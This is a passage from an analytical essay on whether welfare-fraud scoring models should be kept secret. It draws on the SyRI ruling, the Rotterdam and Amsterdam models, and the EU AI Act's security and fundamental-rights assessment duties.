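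The designer also has to know roughly how much money or effort each change takes. Hardt and colleagues' efficient method works when these amounts follow certain patterns, and they prove that in general even a nearly optimal classifier is computationally hard to find. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but they don't consider it a robust solution, because information leaks out and people can often learn about a classifier from its decisions.

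### Which inputs a claimant could change

Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigation costs a claimant with hidden income €4,000 in repayments and fines, and costs an honest claimant the equivalent of €300 in time and worry. Each would change an input to the fraud score if doing so cost less than being investigated.

| Input | What it takes to change it | Who would change it if they knew |
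|---|---|---|
| Age | Impossible | Nobody |
| Language skills | Months or years of lessons | Hardly anybody |
| Household | Registering a partner at another address | Mostly people who are already hiding a partner |
| Number of contacts with the welfare office | A few phone calls | Honest and dishonest claimants |
| A bank account the office doesn't know about | Declaring it | People who would rather stop than be caught |

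Secrecy clearly helps with the household input. It also helps with contacts, though the score becomes more accurate when an honest claimant makes a few calls to avoid a pointless investigation. Publishing the bank account rule would probably reduce fraud, because claimants can change that input only by ending the fraud or moving the money.

Claimants cannot change their age to lower a fraud score, and few will learn a language to do so. Age and language skills are also the inputs most likely to cause discrimination, so the security argument for secrecy is weakest for the inputs the public has most reason to examine. A criminal ring could still use them to recruit claimants with low-risk profiles, which is a reason to withhold the exact weights but hardly a reason to hide that age is an input.

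### What the Dutch state withheld about SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) was a Dutch system for detecting benefit, allowance and tax fraud. It could link 17 categories of data, including work, debts, education and housing. A foundation replaced names with codes, compared the linked files with a risk model and decoded the records that scored above a cut-off. Government analysts then chose whom to name in a risk report, which the state could keep for two years. The law didn't require anyone to tell the people named. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* notes that Parliament passed the law without meaningful debate, after nearly a decade of pilots with no specific legal basis.

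Several civil society groups sued, and a trade union joined them. The state told the court that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. It didn't disclose the risk model or its indicators, because citizens could adjust their conduct if it did. It explained that each indicator earned points and that less probable ones earned more. One of the few examples on record was a person with several lock-up garages who registers many vehicles in a short time.

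The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in February that it couldn't check the state's description of SyRI. It accepted for the purposes of the case that the system didn't use self-learning models, but noted that the law would allow them.

The court then applied the test for limiting a qualified right under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It didn't decide whether the law was clear enough. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, citing undisputed estimates of 153 million euros in social security fraud and at least half a billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing, but the court found that case law doesn't require a state to prove effectiveness in advance.

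The law failed on the balance between this aim and people's privacy. The court gave several connected reasons:

- The law allowed so much data that it was hard to think of any personal data SyRI couldn't use.
- No independent body reviewed a whole project before it began.
- A person named in a risk report could hardly defend herself without knowing how the model worked.
- The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and nobody could check whether the model linked risk to poverty or an immigrant background.

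The court therefore declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It objected that the state had provided neither insight into the model nor other safeguards to make up for the secrecy, but it said that risk profiles don't violate Article 8 in themselves. It also refused to order the state to disclose the models, partly because the claimants could seek disclosure through an administrative court. So a state could probably keep some indicators secret lawfully if an independent body could examine them.

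The state's security argument got little scrutiny. The court didn't know what the indicators were, so it couldn't assess which ones people could change or how hard that would be.

### What Rotterdam's model revealed

Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. The inputs included address, mental health history and hobbies, according to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center reports that Accenture, the city's technology partner, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" and that an alderman said there was "no bias in both the input and output".

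To test such claims, the reporters made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Only Rotterdam handed over the model file, after a year of negotiation. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), city officials accidentally released the training data in the source code of some charts.

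With the data, code and model, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED rebuilt the system and examined its scores. The model used gradient boosted decision trees, a series of small trees of yes-or-no questions in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Anyone who has the model file can change one fact about a person, keep the rest the same and see how the score changes. WIRED's article, carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reports that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and had flaws that made it both inaccurate and unfair. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, another account of the model, points to gender and to language skill, which can stand in for ethnicity. Women and people who struggled with Dutch scored higher.

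The city later told the reporters that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency, CNAF, also said it had never audited its model for bias. This is strong evidence against secrecy, because the officials who could have checked the alderman's claim hadn't done so, and nobody else could.

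Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, before journalists found problems with it, after government-backed external auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. An audit can therefore work without publication. Rotterdam offers no evidence on whether people would game the scores, because the public learned the details only after the city had stopped using them.

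### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair and open model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer examination. The City of Amsterdam described it in a public register of algorithms. The model used 15 data points and learned from historical data. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, from the futurist's newsletter The Digital Speaker, says it was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input so people can see what raised a score.

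According to the same newsletter, the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. Its own analysis then found that the new version treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also expected the new version to be better than staff at identifying which applications needed investigation, and it set up a pilot on live applications to test this.

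The model was neither fair nor effective in the pilot, according to MIT Technology Review's 2025 article. Problems remained, including bias against women, and the city dropped the system. Reweighting can correct a model on old cases without correcting it on new applicants, who may differ from them. Fairness, like an attack success rate, therefore has to be measured in use and again after every change.

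The city gave journalists several versions of the model and data from the pilot. None of the accounts attributes the pilot's failure to applicants who had read the register and changed their answers. This is weak evidence that openness is safe, because applicants have little time or reason to learn the rules during a short pilot. But the pilot shows that a city can publish a model's inputs, test it on real applications and stop when the results are bad.

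### Systems and rulings in 2026

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the DWP still uses its model for Universal Credit advances five years after launch. The department claims the model is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*). Public Law Project, a British legal charity, says in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* that the model has disadvantaged older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The DWP published a fairness assessment in July 2025, so it can evidently report on bias without showing fraudsters how to avoid detection.

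The DWP's answers about other systems need careful reading. In December 2024 a minister said that the department didn't use algorithmic risk scores to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks whether Universal Credit payments are correct (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024)). In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the outcomes by protected characteristic, such as age, sex or disability. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply that the DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that by November the department was testing a machine learning model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review.

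These statements can all be true, because a review isn't formally a fraud investigation. But a claimant who has to prove her entitlement again may not see much difference. The DWP says staff will make every decision and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential. According to the research group Administrative Fairness Lab, only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so about 790 of every 1,000 find nothing to correct. The department could publish that rate for the new model, broken down by age, disability and nationality, without revealing any of its criteria.

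American states face financial penalties if they make too many errors in paying food stamps. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications for mistakes.

South Africa's dispute concerns automated checks of bank accounts and government databases for a monthly grant of 370 rand. The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, a drop that Down To Earth's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* attributes to the updated digital process. The High Court ruled the checks unconstitutional in January 2025, and the government's appeal is pending. The system applied a simple income rule, so its harm didn't depend on a secret score. Rejected applicants could appeal only online, which was little help to people without internet access.

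### Explanations and trade secrets

Companies have their own reason for keeping scores secret. An Austrian phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and she wanted to know why she had been refused.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation she could use to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A formula alone wouldn't be enough, because it isn't concise and intelligible (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an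 Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets ahead of access (datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*).

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union suggests that an explanation could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Hardt and colleagues' Contestant needs exactly this information. If the data is a debt, paying it off makes her a better customer, so the company loses nothing. If a welfare office tells a woman that she would have scored lower as a man, she can't use that to evade investigation, but she can use it to complain of discrimination. The office has a good reason to say less only about inputs such as a registered address, which people could change to avoid investigation.

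The ruling may not apply to every welfare score. It concerns automated decisions under the GDPR, and an office whose staff make the final choice may argue that its score isn't an automated decision. The Hague District Court left that question open for SyRI. The GDPR also lets states pass laws that restrict access in order to protect social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

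### What secrecy protects, and for how long

Raff and colleagues noted that attackers who know less about a model succeed less often, so secrecy can work for a time. But the owner of a good secret, such as a password, can replace it quickly. A welfare office can retrain a model, but it can't easily find new signs of fraud each time the old ones leak.

Secret fraud criteria can become public in several ways. Rotterdam's details took six years to come out, but reporters got a fraud scorecard used by other Dutch municipalities after only four months of information requests, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. Staff who know the criteria could disclose them, and claimants could infer some of them by comparing who got a letter. The criteria could also leak, as Microsoft's secret image-matching code did, or intruders could steal them. The DWP suffered a cyber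 attack in November 2026, though it has found no evidence so far that customer data was lost (IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026)). An office should therefore plan for its criteria becoming known.

Random checks don't depend on secrecy. If a city with 30,000 recipients investigates 300 of them at random each year, each recipient has a 1% chance of being investigated, regardless of what they know about the model. That is a weak deterrent on its own, but the results also show how much fraud the model misses, and whether it finds more fraud in poor districts only because the office looks there more often.

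Where details stay secret, an independent auditor could examine the model, the training data and the outcomes, and publish error rates for each group. This would address much of the court's objection to SyRI while revealing little to fraudsters. It would also support the right to freedom from discrimination under Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, since a woman who sees only her own letter can't tell whether women receive more of them than men.

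An audit doesn't help a claimant whose own score is wrong. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to social security, and a claimant who loses a benefit for two months can lose their home. Article 13 of the European Convention requires an effective remedy, but a remedy is hard to use without knowing what to dispute. The Hague District Court didn't decide whether SyRI violated Article 13.

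This conflict is easier to resolve once an investigation has begun, because the claimant can no longer avoid it by changing an input. The office can then tell her which facts raised her score. If it thinks she would tell others about a criterion they could exploit, it can show that criterion to a judge and explain the rest to her. The office should keep paying her until a person has checked the facts.

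## How European law joins security evidence to rights

Under the European Union's AI Act, when a city buys a fraud model for its welfare office, the supplier will have to document that the model can withstand attacks, and the city will have to document whose rights it might harm. The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as deciding on benefits, scoring people's credit or choosing job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices.

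### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act divides the work between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. A city that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

| Duty | Who carries it out | What it covers | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | A technical file that authorities can demand |
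| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Provider | Errors, faults and attacks | The same file, and in brief the instructions for use |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scores or for pricing life and health insurance | Who may suffer harm, and what the deployer will do about it | The market surveillance authority, a national regulator |
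| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Deaths, serious damage and breaches of rights obligations | The market surveillance authority |

Article 9 resembles the bank's nine steps. According to the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 9*, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It must test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. One threshold could be an attack success rate below 5%, but the provider chooses the number. The provider must then reduce the risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

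Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, which comes close to SHERPA's claim that a system can't be reliable unless it is secure. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats providers must guard against "where appropriate". For systems that keep learning after release, as the bank's filter does, the provider must also limit feedback loops. The article sets no minimum score for any of these requirements.

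The EU Artificial Intelligence Act deals with accidental faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs. Nolte and colleagues explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that machine learning researchers study both as causes of the same problem, an unintended change in a model's output. If a peeling sticker or a deliberately designed one made a model misread the same image, the provider would have to answer for each under a different paragraph. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and hope that technical standards will make up for them.

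Under Article 27, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system may affect, and what specific harm they may suffer. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, it must also describe human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer completes this assessment before first using the system and updates it if it considers that something has changed.

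The definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers the "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". If a hiring model unlawfully rejects older applicants, that is therefore a serious incident, just as a fatal accident is. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers must report most incidents within 15 days and the most far-reaching ones within two days.

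### Which systems, and from when

The welfare scores are the only system from the earlier sections that clearly falls under these rules. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection, so the bank's filter isn't covered. F-Secure's detector and an ordinary email assistant aren't on the list, and a photo scanner that a company runs voluntarily probably isn't either. A medical chatbot is covered if the law treats it as a medical device that needs outside approval. For cars, the Act leaves nearly everything to the type-approval rules, which will have to include similar requirements later.

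The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 was not postponed. However, it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start only on the new dates, so providers presumably have nothing to report under it before December 2027.

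The requirements apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without either file. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design, which matters because retraining can change which attacks work, as it can in cars.

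### The missing standard and the Cyber Resilience Act

The Omnibus gives late technical standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the EU then lists in its Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, have been drafting the AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282.

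The draft standard matters because Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. It could determine, for instance, whether testers must use adaptive attacks. If tests with only known attacks are enough, several of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke might pass.

Other standards don't give a provider this presumption. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, and a company can meet it even if its model is easy to fool.

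The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under a paragraph that the Omnibus added to the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so the provider does not have to prove its cybersecurity twice. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

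A provider might satisfy a general product law with secure passwords and prompt updates and never test the model. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act addresses this danger by stating that the risk assessment for such a system should cover poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. A preamble guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duties of its own, so the practical effect will depend on the standards here too.

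### Where the two files can fail to meet

Suppose a city buys its fraud model from a supplier. The supplier's testers know how often attacks on the model succeed, but the city decides what happens to a claimant with a high score. Someone has to combine these two facts to assess the risk to the claimant's rights.

The Act connects security evidence to rights mainly through the instructions for use. Under Article 15, the provider must declare the model's accuracy there, and Article 13 requires it to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that it has tested and that users can expect. The city must take this information into account in its rights assessment. But the provider doesn't have to hand over the tests, so the city may read that the model is "resilient against common attacks" without learning which attacks the testers tried or how often those attacks succeeded.

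Dividing responsibility this way can also leave a risk that nobody covers. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. If the weakness lies in a form on the city's website, the provider may regard it as the city's problem. The city assesses the system's use "in line with its intended purpose", which does not include attacks. An official could therefore complete the assessment conscientiously, describing every harm from ordinary errors, without considering attackers.

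Some deployers don't have to write a rights assessment. Article 27 covers the listed uses but not AI in regulated products, so a public hospital that uses a high-risk diagnostic device doesn't need one under the Act. A private employer that screens applicants with AI usually doesn't either, unless it provides a public service.

The deployer's rights assessment and the provider's technical file are most likely to come together at the market surveillance authority, which receives the first and can demand the second. Since the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request both through this authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This power is useful, but it depends on someone at the equality body suspecting a problem and knowing what to ask for.

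Supervision is sometimes split between two authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. If a welfare office in another member state buys such a system from a company established in Ireland, the AI Office supervises the company, and the welfare office's national authority supervises the welfare office. The company reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in Ireland. The Omnibus doesn't expressly require the AI Office to tell the authority in the welfare office's country, even if claimants there lost their benefits.

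Incident reporting can also separate an attack from its effects. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, the AI Act requires providers of listed systems to report only breaches of rights obligations if other EU laws already require equivalent reports. A&O Shearman explains that financial companies report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and only incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals, under the AI Act. If an intruder alters a bank's credit model so that it refuses immigrants, the break-in and the discrimination could appear in separate reports, even if the same supervisor receives both.

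Other attacks may not produce a report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system, but providers must report an attack only once it has led to one of the listed harms. A provider that finds poisoned data before it causes such harm does not have to report it, though other cities with the same model would want to know. An attack that leaves no trace looks like an ordinary error, so the provider may never connect the harm to an attack.

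### The Council of Europe's treaty and its method

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence focuses on the people AI affects. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU has signed it. States that join must ensure that AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are identified, assessed and reduced. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply its duties or take other suitable measures. The treaty's article on reliability mentions security only as a requirement that states could impose.

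The treaty doesn't prescribe a method for assessing risk, but the Council's voluntary HUDERIA guide offers one. An assessor first studies the setting in which people will use the system, then involves those it may affect, rates the possible harms by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and draws up a plan to reduce them.

The main practical difference between HUDERIA and the AI Act is that HUDERIA makes involving affected people one of its four parts. *Recital 96*, in the Act's preamble, says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Involving affected people matters for security too, because a claimant may know from experience how a hostile neighbour or former partner could misuse a system, and a tester may not.

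### Adding up losses, or looking at each person

Security teams usually add up likelihood times impact over everyone affected. With $p_i$ as the probability that person $i$ suffers a harm and $h_i$ as its size, the expected loss is

$\sum_i p_i\,h_i$

On this measure, 30,000 people losing €2 each is as serious as one person losing €60,000. The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm (European Commission, *Article 3*), but it doesn't call for adding up the harms to different people.

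A rights assessment considers how severe the harm is for each person affected. It also considers how likely the harm is and how many people it affects, but a small benefit to many people doesn't by itself justify a grave harm to one. The UN Guiding Principles similarly state that a company can't offset a failure to respect human rights by doing good elsewhere.

An invented example shows how the two can lead to different conclusions about the same finding. A city pays benefits to 30,000 people, and its fraud score counts anonymous tips from a web form. Testers find that three false tips push an honest claimant over the cut-off in 18 of 20 attempts. The city then stops her payments until a caseworker visits, which takes six weeks on average. Staff estimate that a former partner, neighbour or landlord tries this against about 20 people a year, so about 18 of them lose their income for about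 six weeks.

Suppose each false alarm costs €2,500 in staff time, late fees and interest on loans, for a total of €45,000 a year. The city could instead keep paying people until a caseworker has checked the tips. Each false alarm would then cost only about €100, or €1,800 in all, but the city would lose €60,000 in unrecoverable payments to fraudsters. If it ignored tips, it would miss €150,000 of fraud.

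| Option | Yearly loss | Worst result for an honest claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Count tips and stop payments at once | €45,000 | Six weeks without income, perhaps eviction |
| Count tips but pay until someone has checked | €61,800 | An unpleasant visit |
| Ignore tips | €150,000 | None from this attack |

The first option has the lower expected loss, so a security team might accept the risk and record it in the register. The average claimant's chance of losing her income this way is only 0.06% a year. A rights assessment would reject the first option, because a person on benefits who gets no money for six weeks may lose her home, and paying her later doesn't give it back. The second option prevents this for an extra €16,800, or 56 cents per claimant. With a milder measure available at that price, it is hard to call immediate suspension necessary.

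The two methods can also rank findings differently. Suppose the testers find that a simple script could overload the payment system and delay everyone's money by a day. They expect this to happen about once a year and to cost each person €2. The expected loss is €60,000 a year, so a register sorted by expected loss puts this finding above the false tips. A rights assessment would probably put it below them, though a day's delay can matter to someone whose rent is due.

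A defender of expected loss could fairly reply that the city left out a cost. If one of the 18 claimants loses her home each year and the city values that at €50,000, the first option costs €95,000 and the second becomes the cheapest. Security teams should put a cost on such harms, but the ranking still depends on the amounts. If paying fraudsters during the check cost €100,000 instead of €60,000, immediate suspension would be the cheapest again, although the evicted claimant would be no better off.

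Severity alone can't settle every case. Every benefits system has some chance of wrongly ruining somebody, so a city that accepted no such risk couldn't run one. Very expensive protection might also take money from other claimants who need it. Rights law deals with this through the proportionality test, which leaves room for judgement, so two assessors could disagree about a more expensive version of the second option.

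Article 9 of the Act contains some of both approaches. The provider must judge the remaining risk of each hazard as well as the total, so it can't use a good average to excuse one bad hazard. But "false tips" is a single hazard for all 30,000 claimants, and at 0.06% a year it could be judged acceptable. To judge that risk correctly, the provider would also have to record the 90% success rate against the people who are targeted, as the bank had to do for the customers whom fraudsters chose.

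### Checklists, self-assessment and unseen tests

Critics of laws like this say companies will turn them into checklists. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes/no checks such as whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A provider with a report of the 90% success rate could truthfully answer yes. Checklists do expose missing work, though. A single yes/no question would have revealed that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. A checklist for security tests should also record the attack success rate, whether the attackers knew the defence, and who accepted the result.

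Another criticism concerns self-assessment. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the only listed uses that currently need assessment by an outside body, so the provider of a welfare score assesses its own system. Earlier assessments give reason to doubt this approach. External auditors cast doubt on Rotterdam's assurance that its model was unbiased, and Amsterdam's favourable analysis of its own model didn't hold up in the pilot.

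Amsterdam's case is also the best evidence that self-assessment can work, since the city dropped the model because of its own pilot, without an outside body forcing it to. Who did the assessment seems to have mattered less than whether it included a test on real applicants and whether the city was prepared to stop. Article 9 permits testing in real conditions but doesn't require it. Outside assessment would help only if there were enough qualified assessors, and the Omnibus cites delays in setting up the national systems for assessors as another reason for postponing the rules.

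Enforcement of the rights assessment is the weakest part of this framework. The Act's main list of offences, which carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, covers breaches of deployers' ordinary duties but not of Article 27, which requires the assessment. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement, so a city that skips its assessment could face a fine in one country and only a warning in another.

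Providers can reasonably object to publishing their attack tests, because a detailed report could serve as instructions for an attacker. The objection is much weaker when the results go to a deployer in confidence, and it hardly applies to the success rate alone. For its assessment, the city in the example needs to know only that false tips work 90% of the time and that the attacker needs nothing but the web form. The Act doesn't stop the city from making disclosure of these facts a condition of the purchase. It would also help if the AI Office's template for rights assessments, which deployers must submit to the authority, contained a question about attacks. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments in the template, which saves work but could also carry over an analysis that considered only leaks.

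Public authorities must also register their use of listed high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the findings of their rights assessment. Anyone can read these entries, except those in areas such as policing and migration. A claimants' group could look up its city's entry, see whether the city had considered false tips, and write to the equality body if it hadn't.
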